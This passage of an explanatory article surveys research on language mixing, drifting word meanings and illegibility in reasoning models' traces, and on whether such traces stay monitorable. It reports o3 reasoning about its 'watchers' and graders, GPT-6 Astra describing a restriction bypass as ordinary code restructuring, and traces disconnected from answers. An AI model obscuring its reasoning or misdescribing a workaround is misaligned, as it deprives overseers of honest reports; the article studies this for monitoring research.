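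The language-consistency reward has a surprisingly strong effect on problems the model has mastered. Suppose all eight responses in a group are right, with four entirely in Chinese and four containing 10 percent English. With an outcome reward alone, the model would learn nothing from this group. With the language-consistency reward added, the totals are 2 and 1.9. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1 and −1, so the small difference in language produces a full-sized update.

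To test whether the language-consistency reward reduces accuracy, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 with and without it. Without the reward, language consistency declined over about 5,000 training steps. With it, consistency stayed stable, math accuracy was about the same, and coding accuracy was slightly lower. The consistency scale on the published plot starts at 0.86, so even without the reward most words were apparently in the target language.

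This experiment is weak evidence that mixing languages helps a model reason, though later papers often cite it for that claim. The result was a slight loss on one coding test in one small model. The loss fits Sullivan and Koller's theorem that limiting drift limits reward, but it could also be a chance difference between two training runs.

Neither measure eliminated the mixing. Nature Asia (2025) lists occasional language mixing among R1's remaining limitations and notes that DeepSeek optimized the model only for Chinese and English.

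### Counting switches

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) counted switches between Chinese and English in traces from models at different stages of training. Their program removes text common to both languages, such as formulas, digits, function names like "sin" and labels like "ABC", then counts a switch wherever the text changes from Chinese characters to English words or vice versa. In one trace, the model writes a Chinese sentence about dividing when x = 0 and ends it with the English word "undefined". The program ignores "x = 0" and counts one switch at "undefined" and another when the model returns to Chinese.

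The table gives results for Chinese versions of the MATH-500 problems. The QwQ models are reasoning models from Alibaba, which also makes Qwen.

| Model | Training | Problems with a switch (%) | Tokens between switches | Tokens not in Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining only | 14.8 | 668 | 1.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT and human preferences | 8.8 | 1,987 | 0.23 |
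| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes RLVR | 77.4 | 217 | 4.28 |
| QwQ-32B | Includes RLVR | 29.2 | 586 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR only | 10.9 | 7,049 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Several stages, including RLVR | 27.1 | 688 | 0.38 |

With English prompts, none of these models switched on more than 0.6 percent of problems.

Li and colleagues identify RLVR as the training stage that triggers language mixing. The QwQ models switch languages on far more problems than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but they also write much longer traces, which gives them more opportunities to switch. Comparing the number of tokens between switches removes most of this effect. By that measure, QwQ-32B-Preview still switches about nine times as often as the Instruct model, and QwQ-32B more than three times as often.

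QwQ-32B switches only slightly more often per token than the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B, which has had no reinforcement learning, and a smaller share of its text is in English. SFT and training on human preferences seem to have suppressed the switching already present in the pretrained model, which then returned. Li and colleagues caution that the QwQ models went through training stages besides RLVR, so the comparison can't isolate RLVR's effect.

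R1-Zero switched languages on fewer problems than R1, the opposite of what DeepSeek's paper would suggest, since only R1 had a language-consistency reward. Li and colleagues think this may be because they used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. DeepSeek's training used random sampling, which sometimes picks less probable English words. But random sampling would affect both models, so this explains the reversal only if it affects R1-Zero more.

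The two measures of mixing also rank the two models differently. R1-Zero switched a tenth as often as R1, but the share of its tokens in another language was more than twice as high. It may have written longer English passages, or answered some Chinese questions entirely in English, which raises the English share without counting as a switch. A reader who knows only Chinese would find a wholly English trace much harder to follow than one with a few borrowed terms, so the number of switches is a poor measure of legibility.

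### Mixing during a training run

Li and colleagues also tracked a single 1.5-billion-parameter model as its training progressed. Other researchers had trained it with GRPO, starting from a distilled version of R1. The problems were in English.

| Training step | Responses with mixed languages (%) | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 65.6 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
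| 600 | 57.8 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 800 | 73.4 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 1,200 | 85.9 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 1,800 | 100 | 0.69 | – |
| 2,400 | 100 | 0.69 | – |

Li and colleagues conclude that language mixing spread because mixed-language responses scored higher, so GRPO reinforced them. This explanation broadly fits the first 800 steps, but at step 1,200 single-language responses scored higher and still disappeared by step 1,800.

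The samples were probably small. All the percentages fit a sample of 64 responses, which would mean the single-language score at step 1,200 comes from only nine responses. The reported averages also seem to pool different problems, so part of the gap may reflect which problems the model answered in mixed languages. The starting rate of 25 percent is odd, because two larger distilled versions of R1 never switched languages on English MATH-500 prompts. The rise to 100 percent is large enough to take seriously, but it may be specific to this small model.

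### Preventing the model from switching

If switching helps a model reason, preventing it should lower accuracy. Li and colleagues tested this by blocking QwQ-32B-Preview from generating English tokens. On Chinese MATH-500 prompts, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, from about 91 to 85 percent, a drop too large to attribute to chance.

On 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam, the model was instead more accurate when it had to reason in Chinese than when it could switch. Li and colleagues suggest that it had seen most questions of this kind in Chinese but still tended to switch to English. Without language restrictions, it got 87.7 percent right with Chinese prompts and 84.3 percent with English ones.

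Li and colleagues acknowledge that blocking tokens may itself hurt performance. The model often ends a Chinese solution with the English words "Final Answer". If it can't write them, it has to continue in a way that may have been rare in training. A useful control would block equally probable Chinese words just as often. If performance also fell by about five points, the loss would have little to do with language.

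Li and colleagues then tested individual switches by either blocking one that the model was about to make or forcing one at a point where both languages were likely. In 2,670 tests on the Gaokao questions, about 76 percent of switches did not affect whether the final answer was right. About 14 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 10 percent did the reverse. Changing almost any word can alter the rest of a long trace, so some of these effects probably have nothing to do with language.

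They used these results to train a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to determine when to allow, block or force a switch. It raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 points on the Gaokao questions. Each Gaokao test set had only about 24 problems, so the Gaokao gain is less than one extra right answer per test.

### Prompts in other languages

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts in 15 languages. The researchers identify the language of each line of a trace and calculate the entropy of the mixture, which is zero if every line is in the same language and rises as the lines spread more evenly over several. This method would usually miss a single English word in a Chinese line, so it picks up longer passages than the method Li and colleagues used.

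The models mixed languages most when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese. One distilled version of R1 reasoned in a mixture of Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese when given an Arabic logic puzzle. Final answers were mostly in the language of the prompt. The models mixed languages more as the puzzles got harder, and more in science and mathematics than in the humanities.

Distilled versions of R1 also mixed languages more than the models they started from. Average entropy on the logic puzzles rose from 0.17 to 0.26 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 0.07 to 0.23 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. DeepSeek had trained these models only with SFT, on examples that were mainly in Chinese and English, and had filtered out reasoning traces with mixed languages. So a model can start mixing languages without any outcome reward, and even without mixed-language examples.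 Learning to reason in Chinese and English seems to be enough to make it more likely to use those languages when the prompt is in another.

To test the effect on accuracy, Wang and colleagues allowed only certain scripts in the trace. For prompts in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, the models did worst when limited to the prompt's own script and much better in Latin letters or Chinese characters. With Hindi prompts, switching to Latin letters raised accuracy by 44 to 115 percent in relative terms, depending on the model. Allowing both Latin letters and Chinese characters worked no better than allowing one of them, so the models benefited from reasoning in a stronger language but gained nothing further from alternating between two strong ones.

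Restricting the trace to Chinese characters hardly affected accuracy on Chinese prompts, unlike in the MATH-500 experiment. The tasks differ, and the models here were distilled from R1, which was trained with a reward for keeping to one language, so they may have switched languages less even without the restriction.

Wang and colleagues also looked at which script the models favoured internally. A language model processes text through a series of layers and predicts the next token from the last one. The logit lens treats an earlier layer as if it were the last and finds the token it would produce. For Hindi prompts, most layers of the 70-billion-parameter model favoured Latin script, and Hindi's own script appeared only near the last layer. On harder puzzles, Latin script became more common in both the layers and the written trace.

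This suggests that the model was already working largely in English-like terms and that more of this appeared in its written reasoning as the problems got harder. But the evidence is only a correlation across seven levels of difficulty, and the influence could also run the other way, since a model that has just written an English sentence is likely to favour Latin letters for the next one.

### A Greek experiment with and without a language reward

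In August 2026, Kirouane and Petrocheilos reported an experiment in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* that changed only the reward. They began with a Qwen reasoning model that never wrote a mainly Greek trace, even for Greek questions. Its traces mixed languages, and typically a third of the letters were Greek. After SFT on traces that matched the language of each question, about 98 percent of its traces for Greek questions were almost entirely in Greek.

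The fine-tuned model also often left out the answer line that the prompt asked for, and it sometimes mistakenly put the answer in the trace. Kirouane and Petrocheilos then used GRPO to train copies of the model on different rewards, with random rewards as a control.

| Reward | Traces in Greek (%) | Missing answer lines (%) | Answers leaked into the trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 97.98 | 24.1 | 3.53 |
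| Random | 98.06 | 22.1 | 3.61 |
| Right answer, answer format and finishing in time | 98.22 | 2.5 | 0.00 |
| The same plus language consistency | 98.02 | 5.6 | 0.04 |

Both meaningful rewards largely repaired the defects. The language-consistency reward was not the reason, since the version without it did slightly better and kept just as many traces in Greek. Another version rewarded the model for following instructions about which language to reason in. When told to reason in English about a Greek question, this model complied 53.9 percent of the time, up from 44.8 percent before GRPO.

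Kirouane and Petrocheilos had expected that without a language reward the model might revert to English. They cite two 2025 studies. In Park and colleagues' study, reasoning drifted towards the model's dominant language during GRPO. In Zhang, Liang and colleagues' study, rewarding only accuracy destroyed language consistency in a smaller model, and a consistency reward restored it without reducing accuracy.

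The Greek model may have avoided this because GRPO can only reinforce what a model already writes. After SFT, only about 2 percent of its traces failed the test for Greek, so there was little mixed text to reinforce. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a quarter of the responses were mixed from the start. The Greek training was also short, with 16,000 responses per reward compared with about 5.3 million for R1-Zero, and each reward was tested in only one run. The experiment shows that a single-language habit can survive some training without protection, but not that it would survive training on R1-Zero's scale.

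### Strategy, habit or drift

Li and colleagues call mixing "a deliberate strategy" that models adopt to reason better. Their best evidence is the 5.6-point loss on MATH-500. But most of the individual switches they tested made no difference, and the model did better on the Gaokao questions without switching. When it got stuck and changed language completely, it often still failed to find the answer. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xie and colleagues in which responses to logic puzzles were more accurate without mixing. Switching can evidently help, but there is little sign that models are good at choosing when to switch.

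A simpler explanation is that mixing is left over from pretraining. Web text contains some mixed-language writing, which a base model learns to imitate. A borrowed word that has no effect on the answer can then survive outcome training, like other vestigial reasoning. This explains why QwQ-32B switches about as often per token as a model that has only been pretrained. It does not explain why mixing increased during training in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model and in the 1.5-billion-parameter one, because a habit that has no effect on the answer should on average stay about as common as it was.

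The third possibility is that the model drifts towards its strongest language. This best explains the direction of the switches. Chinese prompts often led to English text, English prompts almost never led to Chinese, and prompts in other languages led to both. Mixing could still be useful under this explanation. If a model solves more Hindi problems when it reasons in English, an outcome reward will favour English, and the traces may mix the two languages before the model switches fully.

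The reason models switch languages probably depends on the language of the prompt. When a model reasons poorly in that language, switching to a stronger one helps a lot, so outcome rewards would reinforce the switch. Models are already strong in Chinese, and many switches on Chinese prompts are single technical terms or stock phrases, so habit seems at least as likely an explanation. Measuring the task-advantage ratio of each kind of switch before training could distinguish the two explanations, since outcome rewards should promote only the switches that help.

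### Why a mixed-language step can be valid

Switching languages can make a trace harder to read without making its reasoning invalid, because whether a step follows from earlier ones depends on what the words mean. Li and colleagues reproduce a trace in which a model converts the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, which give its distance and direction from the origin. The model writes in Chinese that the usual formula for the angle divides by x, which is 0 here, and then writes "undefined" in English. It continues, partly in English, that the point is on the positive y-axis, so the angle is π/2 and the distance is 3. Each step is correct, and a reader of both languages can check them, but someone who reads only Chinese would find the trace harder to follow.

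A borrowed word can make a step more precise. Li and colleagues point out that one Chinese term for "undefined" can also mean "meaningless", and another can suggest that something has not been defined yet. Switching languages can also make a step less precise, if a model translates a term loosely and then reasons as if the two words meant the same thing.

Keeping to one language does not prevent mistakes. In a problem about triangle ABC, side AC has length √3. The model writes in Chinese that this side is a, although a conventionally denotes BC, and then gives BC the length √3. It switches to English with "Wait, no, in standard notation", relabels the sides correctly and reaches the right answer. A language-consistency reward would lower the trace's score for the English words in the correction, but not for the mistake in Chinese.

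## Garbled wording and shifting word meanings in large deployed models

A trace can stay in one language and still be hard to follow if the model uses words in odd ways. The best-documented case is OpenAI's reasoning model o3. OpenAI has disclosed little about how it trained o3, and users normally see only a summary of its reasoning. But for the study in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the company gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, limited access to the raw traces of o3 and the smaller o4-mini.

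### Strange words in o3's traces

The full paper on that study, by Schoen and colleagues (2025), has an appendix on unusual terminology. The researchers compared each word's frequency in the traces with its frequency in general web text and looked for extreme outliers. Words such as "overshadow", "disclaim", "illusions" and "vantage" appeared in places where they made little sense. "Overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as frequent in the traces as in web text.

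A ratio that large can come from a modest number of uses, because the word is rare online. If a word appears once in every ten million words online, 60,000 times that rate is six in every thousand words, or about three on a printed page. That would be enough to annoy a reader, but the rest of the page could still be clear.

The odd words were even more common on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than in the study's other tests, which put the model in contrived situations designed to tempt it to deceive, so those situations can't be the main cause.

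The unusual terms became more frequent during capability training, the reinforcement learning meant to make o3 better at difficult tasks. "Autop", for example, almost never appeared at first but later became common. Its origin is unclear, and o3 seems to use it for various things related to running and grading tests.

### Ordinary words with new meanings

Some changes are harder to spot because the words look normal. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) compared checkpoints from part of o3's capability training, before any safety training. They tracked the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" across five test scenarios and determined whether each use referred to something in the scenario or to something outside it, such as whoever was monitoring or grading the model.

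In one scenario, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate. "Scoreboard" would ordinarily mean the tally of points in the game, but it could also mean the hidden process that scores the model's behaviour. Someone reading the trace for signs of misbehaviour would need to know which meaning applied. Early in training, o3 rarely used any of the four words. Later it used them more often, and a growing share of the uses referred to something outside the scenario.

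Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find these terms. A search for rare words would easily catch "overshadow" but could miss "scoreboard", and a reader who assumed the usual meaning might not notice anything wrong.

Redwood Research is an AI safety organization, but o3 similarly used "Redwood" loosely for things related to deception, evaluation or alignment. Across the five scenarios, it used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", with a peak rate of about once every 2,900 tokens in one scenario.

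Some of this shift may be a change of subject rather than of meaning. The same checkpoints reasoned more and more about how someone might grade or monitor them. A model that writes more about graders will naturally use "reward" more often for what a grader gives, which is one of the word's normal meanings in machine learning. "Watchers" is also a fairly natural name for people who monitor a model. The looser uses of "Redwood" and "autop" are better evidence that meanings had drifted.

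The comparisons also do not isolate the effect of outcome rewards. They cover reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, but OpenAI has not published the full list of tasks and rewards. Some of the training could have used model graders or penalized long responses, and a length penalty alone would encourage clipped wording.

### Repetition after safety training

The version of o3 that OpenAI released sometimes gets stuck repeating words such as "disclaim" and "illusions", which produces its most garbled passages. In one trace, it wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times before continuing normally. The researchers first attributed this to capability training, but they later gained access to checkpoints from before safety training and found that the heavy repetition was largely absent.

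Safety training for o3 included supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on traces in which a model reasons about OpenAI's rules before acting. The worst of the garbling may therefore have come from supervised training on the traces themselves, which is nearly the opposite of an outcome reward. This is surprising because SFT on good examples is the usual fix for unreadable traces, and DeepSeek used it that way with R1.

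The earlier checkpoints did not write ordinary English either. In excerpts that Schoen and Nitishinskaya published from late in capability training, o3 writes "They can inspect vantage of conversation" and "Myself want to pass (complete tasks)". Another sentence has "makes illusions" in brackets for no obvious reason. A reader can work out most of what these passages mean, but they already contain the odd uses of "vantage" and "illusions". Safety training may have amplified this earlier habit, for instance if the example traces came from a model that shared it.

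This is one comparison of checkpoints from one model, and it can't show which part of safety training was responsible. OpenAI could find out by applying the same safety training to the late capability checkpoint with and without SFT on the traces.

### The GPT-5 passages

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, published similar passages in its 2025 report on GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model. The most garbled passage is a series of fragments, including "Now overshadow" and "Now sedation", with stray quotation marks where words seem to be missing. Between the fragments, the model appears to be planning code.

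In another passage, GPT-5 works out how to improve a program that uses a weaker model to solve coding problems. Most of the passage is readable, but then GPT-5 writes that it "must ensure marinade" and names the weaker model. METR saw "marinade" in many traces and could not determine its meaning. When one user asked GPT-5, it explained the word as shorthand for a strict requirement, which fits the sentence. Others who asked got unrelated explanations, so the model was probably guessing.

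METR labelled the fragmentary passage as cherry-picked. A more typical excerpt is terse but easy enough to follow. In it, GPT-5 notices a label suggesting that it is being tested on whether it refuses harmful requests, and decides to refuse. Later in 2025, METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max listed among its assurances that there was no particular reason to expect GPT-5's traces to be less monitorable than METR would assume.

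The GPT-5 passages add less evidence than an independent example would. "Marinade", "illusions" and "overshadow" also appear in o3's traces, and two models are unlikely to have developed the same odd vocabulary independently. GPT-5 may have been built from o3 or trained on its traces, in which case the two models count as one example of garbled language.

### A gibberish result that depended on the host

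For a while, there seemed to be plenty of evidence of garbled reasoning in other companies' models. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 models and found that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsense phrases, random words and foreign characters into their traces, then gave coherent answers. Traces from Anthropic's Claude models were much more readable. Illegibility increased with question difficulty, and cutting off traces where they became illegible reduced accuracy by 53 percent, so the garbled text appeared to help.

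R1's weights are public, so various companies host copies of it. Some of these copies lapse into what the blogger nostalgebraist (2026) calls "token soup", in answers as well as traces. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist suspected that the host used in the original experiment had set the model up badly, and tested this by running the same code with a different host on the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond, with the answer choices removed. As in the original experiment, R1 answered each question three times and GPT-4o scored the traces, with higher scores for less legible text.

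| Host | Average illegibility score | Right answers (%) | Partly right (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (original) | 4.3 | 36.6 | 23.1 | 40.3 |
| Novita (rerun) | 2.3 | 40.5 | 30.8 | 28.8 |

No trace in the rerun scored above 5. The three that scored 5 had faults such as repetition and convoluted chemical names, but none was gibberish. Both hosts seem to have run the model compressed to 8-bit numbers, so compression alone doesn't explain the difference.

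The accuracy figures suggest that the original host had the faulty copy. On the questions with the most illegible original traces, 78 percent of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48 percent in the rerun. Part of that gap may come from selecting questions by the illegibility of their original traces, but the rerun was also more accurate overall.

Jose found the rerun convincing and accepted that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence. GPT-4o had also given bad scores to some traces that were legible but hard to follow. Jose still thinks some of the results hold up, including the evidence that models get some use out of illegible text. A garbled passage could help a model more than writing nothing, even if a clear passage would have helped more.

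The rerun covers only R1, so it doesn't show that R1-Zero or QwQ is readable. DeepSeek, which controlled its own copy of R1-Zero, reported that the model's traces were hard to read. But the study is no longer good evidence that gibberish is widespread outside OpenAI's models.

### Is drift the default?

Researchers disagree about what these findings imply. Some argue that outcome rewards normally produce drift unless the developer acts to prevent it. They expect familiar words to take on new meanings, as happened with o3, because nothing in the reward ties the words to their public use. The language of private notes and isolated communities also drifts over time. These researchers don't claim that models invent a new language or that the problem can't be fixed. Even modest drift could matter to someone who monitors traces, since "watchers" may be the word that reveals why a model behaved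 well.

This side can also cite Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, in which the solutions of a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family became unintelligible. This evidence has the advantage that the reward and starting model are known.

Others regard o3 as an outlier. They report that traces from DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, GLM, Gemini, Grok and other families read much more like ordinary English, including those of some models that are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. They take this as evidence that strong reasoning does not require strange language. On this view, current rewards do little to determine the style of a trace, so training may preserve a model's initially clear style or reinforce a few odd habits it started with.

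The earlier argument about vestigial reasoning gives this second view some support. Training can make a useless word common by accident, so different runs could end up with different quirks. The argument doesn't rule out useful private shorthand, though, and a clipped style might earn more reward if the developer penalizes length.

The disagreement is hard to settle because developers of readable models may have trained the traces in ways they haven't disclosed. Someone who believes in drift by default can cite unreadable models as evidence and attribute readable ones to hidden pressure on their traces. Unless we know which models had such pressure, readable traces can't count against that belief. The opposing view is similarly hard to test, since its supporters can blame any unreadable model on a bad starting point or a mistake in training.

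DeepSeek also trained R1's traces directly, so we can learn little from their readability about what outcome rewards do by themselves. But o3's traces also had direct supervised training, and they apparently became more repetitive. We therefore can't predict whether traces will be more or less readable just from knowing that they were trained directly.

The evidence from o3 shows that drift can happen during capability training in a frontier model, but not how often. To estimate that, we would need checkpoints from several unrelated models whose developers could confirm that no reward or example had shaped the traces.

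### When graders saw the traces by accident

Developers may put training pressure on reasoning traces even when they intend not to. In its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's traces in about 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes were limited to office work, tasks that required using a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

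Access to the trace may make no difference if the reward code only extracts a final answer. But in some cases the code included preference models, which score text by how much people are likely to approve of it. A preference model that reads a trace could reward polite, orderly reasoning and penalize a frank remark about cheating, which would make the trace more readable but less revealing. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning.

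Training pressure could also have shaped Mythos Preview's reasoning style indirectly, even if the model never faced that pressure itself. Early in training, it learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the oldest had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

A grader had seen Claude's traces before. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two other cases. In Opus 4, the exposure seems to have happened because it was unclear how much of a priority avoiding it was. In Opus 4.6, a separate error affected less than 0.01 percent of samples, concentrated near the end of training.

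Redwood Research suggests that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the larger error. If 8 percent of inputs contain a trace, a sample of 100 has about a 99.98 percent chance of including at least one. For an error affecting 0.01 percent of inputs, the chance of including an affected input is only about 1 percent. A more thorough check would be to change only the trace and see whether the reward changes.

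Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that Claude models put less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's models do, and that these accidents are not the main reason. Claude doesn't sharply separate its thinking from its answers, so training that makes the answers more pleasant may also change the thinking. This would support the view that Claude's traces are readable because of pressure on them, but Greenblatt offers it as a guess.

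In the same post, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its graders from seeing traces. But OpenAI later disclosed that model graders had seen traces in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models, as described in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI discovered this when it built a system to detect the problem and scanned past training runs. It also presented evidence that the exposure had not made the models harder to monitor.

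So for a time neither company knew that some of its rewards could depend on the trace. An outsider who read the traces and trusted the developers' intentions would have wrongly concluded that the rewards did not depend on the traces.

### What developers report about newer models

In a 2026 post on whether models can control their traces, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a more mixed assessment of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. It reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra and found that it reasons in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The testers could generally understand the raw traces, but they found phrases with unclear meanings more often. They expected some of these phrases, such as the names of categories in OpenAI's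 cybersecurity rules, to make sense with the right context.

That assessment used single exchanges. The institute also had preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning may become less legible in the later turns of longer tasks, which account for much of the interest in monitoring.

OpenAI tested how much a second model could infer from Astra's traces about what Astra had done. At most trace lengths, the second model could infer less from Astra's traces than from GPT-5.6 Sol's, mainly because Astra's were often short or empty and left out the evidence. Wording also contributed in one coding test. When Astra got around a restriction, it tended to describe the workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a bypass. Astra's descriptions were readable but less helpful to a monitor.

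Astra may write less because it can solve harder problems without a trace. The institute estimated that, without a trace, Astra could solve half of the mathematics problems rated at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that Astra's training data may have included some of the problems. In a different test, OpenAI told Astra not to think about a trivia question in its trace. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. The trace was entirely legible but had no visible connection to the answer.

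OpenAI found no sign that compressed wording has become a usable secret code. It asked Astra to secretly solve mathematics problems while working on software, using problems that normally took the model between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra solved some, but a monitor with access to everything it wrote and did detected this every time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitorability declined, but reports no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text.

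Anthropic tested for private meanings more directly in Mythos Preview by replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase. Its performance on mathematics problems did not get worse, so the original wording apparently didn't contain useful information that a paraphrase would lose. Applying this test to o3's traces could show whether "vantage" and "marinade" help it reach its answers. The result would be harder to interpret if the paraphraser didn't understand the words, since it might then remove something useful by mistake.

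Astra's design includes a technique called recurrent depth, which makes comparisons with earlier models less informative. The model runs some of its layers repeatedly before it writes each token, so it can do more work without writing anything. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* that some experts worry this design will hasten the loss of readable reasoning. OpenAI says that Astra uses little recurrent depth and attributes the decline mainly to greater capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned against a race towards models that no one can monitor (The Next Web, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, 2026). In a 2025 paper, Pachocki and his co-authors asked developers to report how monitorable their models are.

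### What outsiders can't determine

Someone without access to the training can read a model's traces, count unusual words and compare one release with another. If the company publishes only summaries, they can't do even this, because the summarizing model may have cleaned up the wording. The UK institute found that up to 80 percent of summaries were also missing in some long simulated cyberattacks by Astra. With open models, an outsider can read the raw text but may be studying a fault in the host's copy, as the R1 rerun showed.

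Reading a finished model's traces can't establish whether outcome rewards caused its odd wording, which might have come from pretraining, earlier models' traces, a length penalty or safety training. It also can't establish that a model with readable traces was trained without pressure on them, or that a clearly worded trace accurately describes how the model reached its answer. In its review of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) raises the possibility that continued training could teach models to evade monitoring better. It concludes that ordinary pre-release tests cannot rule this out, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

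A developer with that access could do much better by saving checkpoints throughout training, verifying automatically that no grader sees the traces, and asking people unfamiliar with the model what particular words refer to at each stage. It could then run the same training from two starting models, one with plain traces and one with o3's habits, to see whether both drift or each mostly keeps its original style.
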